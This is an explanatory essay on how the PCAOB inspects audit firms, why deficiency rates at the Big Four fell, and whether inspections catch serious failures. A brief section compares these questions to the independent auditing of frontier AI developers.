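# PCAOB inspections, box-checking audits and the inspection of frontier AI auditors

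## Why audit firms are themselves inspected

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit corporation that oversees the firms auditing companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002, after the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. The board writes auditing standards, disciplines firms that break them, and sends inspectors to read a sample of the firms' work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, oversees the board. An audit is a firm's review of its client's accounts, and an inspection is the regulator's review of the audit firm. Critics make a similar complaint about both, that a complete file can win approval while the danger that matters goes unnoticed.

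### What a clean opinion promises

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and the auditor gives an opinion on them. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), the standard on an auditor's general duties, the auditor needs "reasonable assurance" that the statements, taken as a whole, are fair "in all material respects" before giving a clean opinion. Both phrases limit what the auditor promises. An error is material if a reasonable investor would care about it, so a misplaced $10,000 at a company earning billions ordinarily is not material, though a small sum can be if it turns a loss into a profit. Reasonable assurance means a high level of confidence, short of certainty.

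The board's risk standards, which Justia (2010) reproduces, express the shortfall as audit risk, the risk that the auditor gives the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. It depends on how likely such a misstatement was and how likely the auditor's tests are to miss it, and textbooks multiply the two. Suppose an auditor puts the chance of a material misstatement at 40% and will accept an audit risk of 5%. The tests may then miss such an error no more than one time in eight (0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 0.125). Auditors rarely have figures this precise, but the example shows how much the result depends on the initial judgement. If the true chance was 80%, the same tests leave an audit risk of 10%, and the team can carry out every test perfectly without noticing the higher risk.

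The duty covers fraud as well as honest error. SEC staff stressed this in a 2022 statement, *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, and described auditors as gatekeepers. At many companies the auditor also gives an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, meaning the company's procedures for keeping its accounts right, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment cannot also record it.

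The workpapers record what the audit team tested, what it found and why its conclusion follows, and anyone who later wants to judge the audit starts with them. When the PCAOB (2024) adopted AS 1000, it also cut the time a firm has to assemble the final file of workpapers from 45 days to 14, which leaves the firm less time to improve the file after it issues its opinion.

Auditors must also make a going concern assessment, which considers whether there is substantial doubt that the company can keep operating for a reasonable period. This is the closest an audit comes to a view on the company's survival, but that view is limited. Auditors have no responsibility for predicting future events, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, explains in *Bank Financial Disclosures* (2026). The going concern standard has changed little since 1988. The PCAOB has been trying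 to revise it since 2009, and a proposal planned for 2025 had still not appeared by June 2026. Board staff told GAO that investors and the industry hold competing views, and that this standard attracts unusual interest because it requires the auditor to give an opinion on the business itself.

### The client pays

Investors rely on the auditor's opinion, but the company being audited pays for it. The audit committee, a group of directors with no ties to management, formally hires the auditor, which puts some distance between the auditor and the managers whose figures it checks. Investors still cannot tell a careful audit from a careless one when the opinion comes out.

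The economist Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality in 1981 as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and then reports it. Payment by the client mostly affects the reporting, because an auditor who expects many more years of fees has something to lose by challenging management. Arruñada (2026), in *Observable but not verifiable*, points out that expected profits also encourage honest reporting, since a firm with many clients risks its reputation with all of them on each opinion, and no single client's fees should be worth that loss. He thinks regulators should strengthen this private discipline instead of replacing it. The argument is reasonable, but reputation disciplines only auditors who expect their failures to be discovered.

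### Enron and the end of peer review

Andersen had a strong reputation to lose, built over 89 years according to *Inside Arthur Andersen* (2003), a book on the firm's fall. Enron also paid it as both auditor and consultant. Frontline questioned Andersen's former chief executive about this double role in the television interview *Joseph Berardino*. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

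Enron had used partnerships outside its own balance sheet to hide debt and inflate its profits. As this came to light in late 2001, staff at its audit firm, Andersen, destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. By the end of August, Andersen's American workforce had shrunk from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000. When the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, Andersen was no longer operating as an audit firm.

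Under a programme that the accountants' professional body had run since the 1970s, each large firm, including Andersen, had a rival firm examine its quality control every three years. The firm under review chose and paid its reviewer, so the review had the same conflict of interest as the audit. The reviewer might also come under review itself later. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and passed it. The result came out in January 2002, a month after Enron had filed for bankruptcy.

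Andersen then sought an outsider with more authority, asking Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman, to lead an independent oversight board for the firm. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-948* lists him as a witness in that role. According to a 2026 account of the PCAOB's origins by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, the scandals had shown that self-regulation neither detected nor prevented massive fraud. Congress went further than Andersen had with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which took inspection away from the profession and gave it to the PCAOB. Audit firms no longer choose their reviewer, and exactly two of the board's five members may be certified accountants.

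Having the PCAOB inspect audit firms leaves the problem of who checks the PCAOB. The SEC approves its budget and standards and can examine its work, but GAO found that the SEC's examination of the inspection programme, begun in September 2025, was its first since 2009. SEC officials attributed the gap to limited resources and a shortage of staff with the right experience.

### Was Andersen the problem, or one partner?

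Demetrios Logothetis, who became the PCAOB's chair in February 2026 after four decades at Ernst & Young, attributes the Enron failure to how Andersen ran itself. He told the board's investor advisers in April 2026 that the firm let each signing partner make the final decision on a client's accounting, as Ho (2026) reported in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*. Andersen had technical experts for hard questions, but on Enron, Logothetis said, they "told the partner exactly what the accounting should be, and he ignored it".

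In June, Logothetis gave a more guarded version in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, saying that responsibility at Andersen had become too spread out for the right answer to prevail reliably. He also cited Adelphia, a cable company that collapsed in 2002. Its auditor was Deloitte, the firm that had passed Andersen. Deloitte had flagged Adelphia as risky and assigned a special review partner, but according to the SEC, that partner's involvement gave the firm no effective control over the outcome.

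The diagnosis is convenient for a chair who wants inspectors to spend more time on how firms are run, and there is little evidence that Andersen was unusually bad. GAO (2002), a paper by the agency's then head, David Walker, called Andersen "hardly a rogue firm" and cited SEC data showing that, until 2001, Andersen's clients had generally restated their earnings less often than the other big firms' clients. Perhaps the partners' freedom did little harm outside a few clients, or perhaps the other firms had equally serious weaknesses and restatements come too late and too seldom to expose them. According to *Inside Arthur Andersen*, the firm's own staff preferred a more comfortable view, that what one office did was no reflection on the whole firm.

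### Three complaints under one name

Much of the thinking behind the charge of box-checking comes from Michael Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, noticed that since the early 1980s auditing had spread in Britain and North America from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. He attributed this growth to political demands for accountability. Good teaching is hard to observe directly, so the auditor examines the school's systems for monitoring it, and the school learns to produce the records the auditor needs. This gives everyone some reassurance, whether or not the lessons improve.

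Critics objected that Power had not explained what keeps these effects going. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he answers with a model in which creating the audit trail itself shapes how an organisation works.

In arguments about financial audits, "box-checking" covers at least three different complaints, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

People sometimes use "box-checking" to mean that documentation has replaced judgement. Arruñada gives the example of a bank's auditor who can see that a borrower has drawn its credit lines to the limit, is paying suppliers late and has lost a key customer. The loan is probably going bad. But the borrower has not defaulted and no agency has downgraded it, so the auditor has nothing that would prove the point to a court or an inspector. Waiting is safer for the auditor, because the file will look fine. Logothetis recalled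 a related habit from his years at Ernst & Young: for risky clients that inspectors might select, firms "send an army of people out there to review their workpapers". Arruñada's argument is theoretical, and he concedes its main difficulty. If inspectors stopped insisting on provable evidence, they could not tell an honest mistake from negligence. If they tried to reward judgement instead, firms would start documenting their judgement, which would create more boxes to check.

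A different complaint is that the auditor followed the process and the opinion was still wrong. Some of this is unavoidable, since reasonable assurance does not rule out a forgery good enough to defeat sensible tests. Cases like Adelphia are more troubling, because the firm started a special review as a safeguard and it made no difference. It is more useful for an inspector to ask whether the reviewer could have stopped the firm from signing than whether the review took place. An auditor can also sign without enough evidence and turn out to be right, so a count of procedural faults is only a rough guide to how many opinions were wrong.

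Audits can also miss dangers that lie outside what the auditor was asked to examine. A clean opinion covers a company's accounts as of a certain date, not whether its business model will last. The public tends to assume it covers both, as it did when three large American banks failed in 2023 within months of receiving clean opinions. Better inspections do little about this, because inspectors hold auditors to the standards and cannot fault them for leaving out a question the standards don't require them to address. Someone first has to broaden what auditors are asked to examine, and the long struggle over the going concern standard suggests how hard that is.

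### Two meanings of "systemic"

Logothetis also describes "systemic quality control deficiencies" at the audit firm Marcum. Marcum took on large numbers of SPACs (shell companies that raise money to buy a private business) and, according to regulators, grew faster than it could manage. A firm's quality control system is its set of policies for keeping audits sound, from staffing to internal review. A firm-wide defect is a weakness in that system that affects many of the firm's audits.

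Systemic risk is a danger that can spread from one organisation to others or to the public. Officials at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told GAO, as an example, that an auditor's going concern warning about one bank could set off trouble at others.

A firm-wide defect need not create systemic risk, because the audit firm's clients may be unconnected and the losses may stop with their investors. Systemic risk can also arise without a defective firm. Arruñada argues that if every bank's auditor waits for the same kind of provable evidence, losses that built up gradually and at different times reach the accounts all at once, which worsens the shock. Each of those auditors might pass inspection. The PCAOB's new quality control standard, QC 1000, is aimed at firm-wide defects. It takes effect on December 15, 2026, after final SEC approval, which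 Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB.'* The standard would not obviously help keep losses from reaching the accounts all at once, and could make the problem worse if it led every firm to adopt the same cautious habits.

### The same question about AI

A frontier AI audit is an independent check of a leading AI developer's claims and practices on safety and security. The auditor uses non-public material, such as internal test results or an unreleased model.

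The question of who checks the auditor arises with frontier AI for the same reasons it did with Andersen. Outsiders have to rely on a conclusion about material they cannot see. The developer controls that material and may also be paying the auditor, so an auditor who presses too hard risks losing both the access and the work. Power (2026) raises a further worry in *Auditability in the digital age*, an essay on auditing in general. He argues that as organisations come to run on algorithms, their auditors will have to use algorithms too, and that at the extreme the human auditor merely looks after analytical models that nobody can audit. Someone who uses one AI model to judge the safety of another is already some way towards that extreme.

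## How a PCAOB inspection works

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the PCAOB to inspect a firm every year if the firm regularly audits more than 100 issuers (companies that sell securities to the public), and at least once every three years if it audits 100 or fewer (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7214*). George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the board, writes in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that only six firms are large enough for annual inspection. The board can also order a special inspection at any time, on its own initiative or at the SEC's request.

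A firm cannot decline an inspection. The PCAOB's rules, *Section 4. Inspections*, require the firm and its staff to hand over any record that inspectors request, let them copy it, and answer their questions. Inspectors may select an audit for review even if it is the subject of a lawsuit.

Suppose a firm called Hale performs 1,000 audits of listed companies a year, and the PCAOB will inspect 55 of them. This proportion is realistic. In 2025 inspectors reviewed 64 audits by KPMG, one of the four largest firms, and figures in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) imply that KPMG performed roughly 700 to 1,100.

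### Which audits the inspectors choose

Hale has no say in the selection. Inspectors choose most audits because they suspect a higher risk of material misstatement. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* lists factors they consider, including economic trends, the company's industry and size, the partner in charge and the results of earlier inspections. They choose others at random, so that no partner can be sure of avoiding inspection. A separate "target team" chooses a few more to study a particular topic, such as the audit work that firms now send to offshore service centres. Of the 64 KPMG audits, 48 were chosen by risk, 12 at random and 4 by the target team.

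Inspectors review only part of each audit, concentrating on areas that are complex, large or often badly audited. At KPMG they looked at revenue in 43 of the 64 audits, inventory in 20, investment securities in 10, and banks' allowances for bad loans in 8.

### The odds of catching one disaster

Suppose that in one of Hale's 1,000 audits, the team failed to notice that the client had invented much of its revenue. If inspectors drew all 55 audits at random, they would have a 5.5% chance (55 ÷ 1,000) of picking this one, no matter how bad it was. If Hale missed the same fraud three years in a row and inspectors made a fresh draw each year, they would have only a 15.6% chance (1 − 0.945³) of picking that client's audit at least once.

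Now suppose the inspectors choose 44 audits by risk and 11 at random, which is close to the KPMG mix. They rate 200 of Hale's audits as high risk, pick 44 of those, and draw the other 11 from the 956 remaining audits. If the disastrous audit is among the 200, its chance of selection is 44 ÷ 200, or 22%, and the random draw raises this to 22.9%. If the inspectors did not rate it as high risk, only the random draw can select it, and its chance is 11 ÷ 956, or about 1.2%.

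Compared with a lottery, risk-based selection therefore makes detection about four times as likely when the inspectors suspect the right client, and just over a fifth as likely when they don't. Inspectors rate 20% of all audits as high risk, so risk-based selection beats a lottery overall if they have a better than 20% chance of giving the disastrous audit that rating. If that chance is 70%, the overall chance of picking the disastrous audit is about 16%.

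To find a problem, inspectors have to pick the audit and also review the part of the file where the problem is. The table below shows the chances above multiplied by the shares of KPMG audits in which inspectors looked at revenue (67%) and investment securities (16%).

| How inspectors choose the 55 audits | Chance of picking the disaster | Chance of picking it and reading revenue | Chance of picking it and reading investment securities |
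|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 5.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Mostly by risk, and they rate it high risk | 22.9% | 15.4% | 3.6% |
| Mostly by risk, and they do not | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The last column is too pessimistic for a bank, because inspectors would look at its securities far more often than average. It is more accurate for a manufacturer with a problem in an account that nobody expected to matter.

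The KPMG report gives some indication of how well inspectors identify deficient audits. Over the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inspections, 31 of the 139 audits that inspectors chose by risk (22%) had a deficiency serious enough to leave the auditor's opinion without proper support, compared with 5 of the 47 (11%) chosen at random or by the target team. In 2023 alone, the risk-based choices turned up deficiencies no more often than the rest. These numbers are small, and inspectors may look at harder areas when they already suspect an audit. The results suggest that inspectors choose better than chance, but they are weak evidence about whether inspectors can recognise a disaster in advance, since most deficiencies are far less serious.

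### Reading the file

Inspectors work mainly from the workpapers, but they also interview the people who did the audit. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit should be able to follow the workpapers, according to the *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) from the Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body.

Say one of the 55 audits is of a furniture maker that values its unsold stock at $200 million. The file shows that Hale's team counted the stock, but the inspectors find no test of whether the older sofas would sell for the value the company gives them, so they ask the team. If the team can point to a test that the inspectors overlooked, the inspectors drop the matter. Otherwise they send Hale a comment form describing the suspected deficiency, and Hale may reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the matter in the report.

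Nobody in this exchange has established whether the stock is really worth $200 million, and the inspectors usually can't. According to the PCAOB's 2026 inspection procedures, they have only the information the auditor kept and the company's public disclosures. They have no direct access to the company's management or books. They may interview the chair of the company's audit committee, and they spoke to nearly 300 chairs in 2020. They have no other contact with the company, according to the Center for Audit Quality.

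This limits what an inspection can discover. If the furniture maker gave Hale a forged bank statement, the inspectors will see a copy of the same forgery. They can criticise Hale for not asking the bank directly. If Hale did ask, and an accomplice at the bank confirmed the balance, the file will look fine to the inspectors as well.

In the auditors' defence, their trade body, the Center for Audit Quality, reported in 2026 that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement of the company's accounts. That supports its point that a deficiency in an audit rarely leads to a correction of the accounts. It is weaker evidence that the other accounts were right, again because the inspectors had no means of checking most of them.

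Besides reviewing individual audits, inspectors look at how Hale runs itself. They may interview its leaders, read partners' personnel files to see whether pay and promotion depend on good auditing or on sales, and examine how the firm decides which clients to accept. They can also review an audit that Hale's internal reviewers have already checked and compare the results. This seems especially useful because if Hale's reviewers passed an audit in which inspectors found a serious flaw, the firm has a problem with its internal review as well as with the audit.

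### What goes into each part of the report

Part I.A of the report covers audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. The furniture maker's audit belongs there, even though the sofas may be worth the full $200 million.

In two cases from KPMG's report, the audit file contained a test of the right thing, but the test didn't support the conclusion. In the first, a bank's internal reviewers checked the risk ratings on its commercial loans, which fed into the bank's estimate of its loan losses. KPMG tested this review as one of the bank's controls, but didn't consider that the reviewers hadn't finished their plan for the year. In the second, a financial company held assets for its customers that it could reach only with passwords stored on mobile devices. KPMG had identified a fraud risk and watched the company use the devices after the end of the year, but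 did nothing more to establish that the company had access to them on the date of the accounts.

Part I.B covers other breaches of the board's standards and rules. Hale would appear there if it filed the required form naming the other accounting firms that worked on an audit but left out its affiliate in Mexico. Much of Part I.B consists of paperwork errors, but the PCAOB also included a KPMG audit in which the published opinion described audit procedures that the firm had not performed.

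Part I.C lists apparent breaches of the independence rules. It would include a Hale manager who owned shares in a company whose audit she worked on. Firms find many of these breaches themselves. KPMG reported 19 possible breaches at 17 clients over 12 months, while the inspectors found one in the 61 audits they checked for independence. A high number may mean that a firm is careless or that it searches thoroughly, so the PCAOB warns against comparing firms by these numbers.

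Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality control system. Suppose that in six of the 55 audits, Hale's teams relied on clients' spreadsheets without checking the data in them. The inspectors look for a common cause and find that Hale's partners have too many clients, and that the firm pays them mostly for winning new ones. These problems are firm-wide, so they have probably affected some of the 945 audits that nobody inspected. For an investor in one of those companies, Part II is the most useful part of the report, but the PCAOB must initially withhold it.

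Readers can't work out what is in Part II from the rest of the inspection report. The PCAOB tells them not to infer a quality control criticism from any deficiency, or combination of deficiencies, in Part I. In discussion papers for a planned redesign of inspections, PCAOB staff have suggested replacing the labels I.A, I.B and I.C with a scale of severity.

### From draft to publication

Hale receives a draft of the report and has 30 days to respond. The five-member board can adopt the draft, change it or send the inspectors back to do more work, and a majority vote makes the report final. Hale's response becomes part of the report, except for anything the board agrees to keep confidential.

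If Hale still disagrees with a finding, it can ask the SEC to review it, provided Hale disputed the finding at the draft stage or the finding was not in the draft. Hale has 30 days to ask under the SEC's Rule 140, reproduced in Deloitte's *Subpart A — Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (Regulation P)*. The SEC then has 30 days to decide whether to take the case and, if it does, normally another 75 to reach a decision. The PCAOB cannot publish the disputed passage during this time unless the SEC orders otherwise, so a firm can keep a finding out of public view for about four and a half months even if it loses.

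The SEC considers whether the finding was "arbitrary and capricious" or otherwise inconsistent with the purposes of the Act. This test is hard for a firm to meet because a finding can be debatable without being arbitrary. The decision affects only publication, so Hale could win and still face disciplinary action over the same audit.

These decisions are normally secret, so outsiders have to guess at them from the redactions. King & Spalding, a law firm that represents auditors, tries to do this in *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026). Several recent reports had passages missing "pending resolution" of a request for SEC review. The PCAOB later reissued one with a label that no longer described the matter as pending, which King & Spalding takes as a sign that the audit firm won.

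King & Spalding advised audit firms in July 2026 that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings, given the new leadership at the SEC and the PCAOB. It also suggested that a firm ask the SEC to order the removal of any reference to the redaction, so that clients would not know there had been a finding to ask about. This is sensible advice for the audit firm, but it would remove the last public trace of a decision that outsiders already cannot examine. They could not tell whether the regulator had correctly thrown out a weak finding or given in to pressure over a sound one.

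On August 13, 2026, the PCAOB published its reports on its 2025 inspections of the six largest firms (PCAOB, 2026). The KPMG audits it inspected mostly covered financial years ending in 2024, so many of the accounts were more than a year and a half old by then. The PCAOB also withholds the companies' names. Hale's furniture maker would appear as "Issuer A", identified at most by its industry sector, and its shareholders would not learn that the finding concerned their company.

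The PCAOB warns that an inspection report is not meant to be "a balanced report card or overall rating tool" and gives no assurance that the firm's audits, or its clients' accounts, are free of problems the report doesn't describe. Inspectors favor audits that are likely to have problems, so if they found serious deficiencies in 11 of Hale's 55 inspected audits, it would not follow that about 200 of its 1,000 audits were deficient. If they found none in the 55, that would not show that the other 945 were sound either. People still use the reports as ratings, mostly by comparing deficiency rates (the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A deficiency). By Kramer's count, the rate at the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8% in a single year.

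A deficiency in the report is also not a finding of misconduct. Inspectors can refer possible misconduct to the PCAOB's enforcement division, and the board can pass information to the SEC and other authorities. Enforcement is a separate process in which the firm can contest the evidence before a hearing officer. Penalties can include fines and a bar on auditing public companies, and the firm can appeal to the board, then to the SEC and then to the federal courts. The rules let the board decide when a referral is appropriate, so a firm can accumulate deficiencies for years without facing an enforcement case.

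### Twelve months to fix it in secret

Part II stays secret because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires it. If Hale deals with a quality control criticism to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report, the board cannot publish that criticism in Hale's report. Otherwise, the board publishes it after any SEC review. On September 1, 2026, for example, the PCAOB (2026) released additional parts of two earlier reports because the firms had not fixed their problems in time.

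The main argument for secrecy is that it gives the firm a reason to act. Hale wants to avoid publication, and the only sure way to do that is to fix the problem. If the PCAOB published every criticism immediately, Hale's reputation would already be damaged, and the firm might put its effort into disputing the criticism. Secrecy also makes it easier for Hale to talk frankly with inspectors about what went wrong, which the PCAOB encourages firms to do early in the 12 months. The board does publish criticisms of even the largest firms, as it did with Deloitte in 2011. It stressed in its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* how much time it spends checking whether such large firms have made enough progress.

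However, the people relying on Hale's audits don't know about the problem while it persists. In an example timeline from the PCAOB's staff, inspectors review audits of 2024 accounts during 2025, the report is dated March 2026, and the firm has until March 2027 to fix its quality control. Investors would first read about an unfixed defect more than two years after the date of the accounts. If the firm did fix it, they would never read about it, although the defect may have weakened hundreds of audits in the meantime. Hale may tell its clients' audit committees about Part II, and Kramer urges committees to ask, but ordinary shareholders have no such opportunity. The board can publish general summaries of quality control problems, but it cannot name the firms unless the information is already public.

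Much depends on which fixes satisfy the board, and secrecy about this is harder to defend. The PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff discussion paper that the board has not adopted, examines 34 firms' attempts to fix their problems. Many of the successful attempts involved new templates and checklists, or compulsory training with nearly full attendance and a test at the end. Other firms made deeper changes by hiring experienced reviewers, moving work away from overloaded partners or imposing financial penalties. The board ruled against firms that merely asserted that their staff took due care, or that adopted a policy their teams then ignored.

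The staff also found that later inspection results do not determine whether a firm passes. A firm can pass with well-designed and documented remedies even if its next inspection goes badly, or fail with poorly designed ones even if that inspection goes well. This is reasonable, because a few dozen audits are a noisy test and a new policy may need more than a year to show results. But it means Hale could redesign its spreadsheet template, train everyone to use it, satisfy the board and keep the original criticism secret, while its teams went on trusting spreadsheets they hadn't checked.

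It seems reasonable to keep the PCAOB's criticism of a firm private for a year to get the firm to fix the problems. Keeping it private permanently is harder to justify, because outsiders can never compare the criticism with the remedy and judge whether the board was too easily satisfied. If Congress changed the law, the PCAOB could publish both after the year ended, and a firm would still have good reason to show that it had solved the problem.

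## What the fall in deficiency rates does and does not show

In 2022 and 2023, PCAOB inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies (too little evidence to support the auditor's opinion) in 26% of the audits they reviewed at the Big Four: Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). The rate fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell the most, from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The four firms' clients make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market, so it matters whether the rate fell because audits improved or because inspections became less demanding.

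The inspection reports published in August 2026 confirm these figures. The counts below come from the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) and report on KPMG. The range for Deloitte in 2024 follows from the combined rate of 20%.

| Inspection year | EY | KPMG | PwC | Deloitte | All four |
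|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22 of 59 (37%) | 15 of 58 (26%) | 10 of 57 (18%) | 12 of 56 (21%) | 59 of 230 (26%) |
| 2024 | 18 of 64 (28%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 9–11 of 63 (14–17%) | 50–52 of 255 (20%) |
| 2025 | 3 of 64 (5%) | 8 of 64 (13%) | 6 of 64 (9%) | 3 of 64 (5%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |

About half of the latest fall happened at EY, which had 15 fewer deficient audits than the year before.

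PCAOB staff published wider results in October 2026, covering 780 audits at 143 firms. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the rates for each group. "Network" firms belong to one of the six large global networks, those of the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton.

| Group of firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| Six US network firms | 26% | 13% |
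| Other US firms inspected annually | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US network firms | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

According to GAO, the PCAOB had 14 firms on annual inspection in 2024 and reviewed 434 of their audits. George Kramer, the former PCAOB lawyer, counts only six firms large enough for annual inspection, but he leaves out the other US firms in the table that the PCAOB inspects every year.

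BDO and Grant Thornton still had deficiency rates of 34% and 33% in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

### Whether it could be luck

Kramer's September 2026 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog makes the most detailed case for distrusting the new figures. He puts the chance that random variation explains EY's improvement at 1 in 6,000, and at 1 in 14,000 for the Big Four together. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the calculations, and Kramer then checked them.

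The EY figure is easy to recompute. EY had 21 deficient audits over the two years, out of 128. If nothing had changed, each of those 21 was as likely to turn up in 2025 as in 2024, and the chance that three or fewer would turn up in 2025 is about 1 in 3,600. EY is also the firm that stood out among four, so a fair test should allow for four chances to find a striking result, which brings the odds to roughly 1 in 900. That is still far too unlikely to put down to luck. (Strictly, these are the odds of so large a drop if nothing had changed, which is not the same as the odds that nothing had changed.)

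Confidence intervals lead to the same conclusion. With three deficient audits out of 64, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying deficiency rate is 1% to 13%. The interval for 2024 is 18% to 41%, so the two do not overlap.

The declines at the other firms were smaller. KPMG's fall from 13 to 8 and PwC's from 10 to 6 could each easily be due to chance. The combined rate for KPMG, PwC and Deloitte fell from about 17% to 9%, and a drop that large would happen by chance roughly 1 time in 100. Something probably changed at those firms too, but the evidence is much weaker without EY.

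### Whether inspectors chose easier audits

A switch from hard audits to easy ones would lower the deficiency rate without any change in the firms' work, but the broad mix of selections hardly changed. At each of the Big Four, inspectors chose 48 audits by risk and 12 at random in both 2024 and 2025, and the target team added three or four.

That leaves open whether the 48 risky audits were as risky as before. The audits that inspectors did not choose by risk provide a useful check because a change in how inspectors judge risk should have little effect on them. The PCAOB's reports give enough detail to separate the two groups.

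| Inspection year | Big Four audits chosen by risk | Chosen at random or by the target team |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |
| 2024 | 45–47 of 192 (23–24%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |
| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

The rate fell in both groups, which is hard to explain by a change in the risk-based choices alone. It also fell for revenue, the area that inspectors review most. They found deficiencies in 20 of the 179 Big Four audits where they reviewed revenue in 2024 (11%), and in 8 of 185 in 2025 (4%).

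The choice of audits to inspect may still have contributed a little to the fall. After three large banks failed in spring 2023, the PCAOB added bank audits to its 2023 and 2024 inspections. GAO reports that financial companies made up 96 of the 434 audits at annually inspected firms in 2024, more than any other industry. Loan-loss estimates are difficult to audit, so returning to a normal number of banks would probably lower the deficiency rate somewhat. But inspectors looked at loan-loss allowances in 14 audits at KPMG, PwC and Deloitte in 2025, down from 19, which is too small a change to explain much of the fall.

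### What EY's 5% means for its other audits

The range of 1% to 13% for EY accounts only for chance in which audits inspectors selected. Inspectors did not choose most of the 64 audits at random, so the range can't be generalized to all of EY's audits.

Suppose EY performs 1,500 audits a year and inspectors would rate 300 of them as high risk. The 300 is invented, but the total is realistic, since EY reported possible independence breaches at 62 clients and the PCAOB put these at about 4% of the firm's audits. Inspectors found deficiencies in 3 of the 48 EY audits they chose by risk, or about 6%. At that rate, about 19 of the 300 high-risk audits would be deficient.

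For the other 1,200, the only evidence is the 16 audits chosen at random or by the target team. None had a deficiency, but that is compatible with a true rate as high as 21%, or about 250 of the 1,200. So EY's rate across all 1,500 could be as low as 1% or as high as 18%, even if the 6% is exactly right. Inspecting more random audits would narrow this range more than inspecting more high-risk ones, which would mainly make the published rate more precise.

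Even a random sample would miss deficiencies in the parts of each audit that inspectors don't read. The PCAOB warns that its results "are not necessarily comparable over time or among firms", because the mix of audits and areas changes from year to year. The warning is sensible, but such changes don't adequately explain a fall from 18 to 3 when the number of audits was the same and the mix was nearly the same.

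### The case for better audits

EY called its improvement the "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, according to *AI* (2026), an item on the website TheCorporateCounsel.net. The investment included AI tools and more training, and EY moved routine work elsewhere so that audit teams could spend their time on harder questions. Richard Jackson, a technology executive in EY's audit practice, told CFO Dive that the earlier deficiency rate had been "unacceptable" to the firm.

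EY's explanation is plausible, because a deficiency is often a step that a team left out or did not take far enough, and standard software can make such omissions less common. But the software might not make auditors any better at spotting fraud, in which case the improvement would be real but narrower than the rate suggests. EY also has an obvious interest in crediting its investment, and it has not published anything that would let an outsider test how much of the fall the investment produced.

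The PCAOB's account has become more cautious. In September 2025 George Botic, then its acting chair, told investor advisers that early results showed the firms' efforts "positively impacting audit quality", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). By October 2026 his successor, Demetrios Logothetis, was saying only that the board was "working to identify the factors that produced these results", as Jha reported.

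Deficiency rates started falling before the PCAOB's leadership changed. The Big Four's rate fell to 20% in the 2024 inspections, and the PCAOB published those results in March 2025, while Erica Williams, the chair through most of the high-rate years, was still in charge. EY's rate had fallen from 46% to 37% to 28% by then.

The improvement among smaller American firms is harder to interpret. Their rates fell by more percentage points than the Big Four's, though presumably few of them had a billion dollars to invest. Some of the fall may reflect which firms were in each group, especially among firms inspected every three years, because the PCAOB inspects a different set of them each year. But if inspectors had become more lenient with everyone, we would also expect rates to fall sharply at many unrelated firms at the same time.

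However, the rate for foreign members of the global networks rose slightly, from 24% to 26%, although the PCAOB inspected them too. If the PCAOB had become more lenient in general, that rate should have fallen. Regulators elsewhere saw no improvement either. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that members of the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, which include the PCAOB, had findings in 35% of the network firms' audits they inspected in 2025, up from 34% a year earlier and 26% in 2022. So either the American firms improved while the foreign members of their networks did not, or inspectors changed how they treated the American firms.

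### A change in what counts as a deficiency

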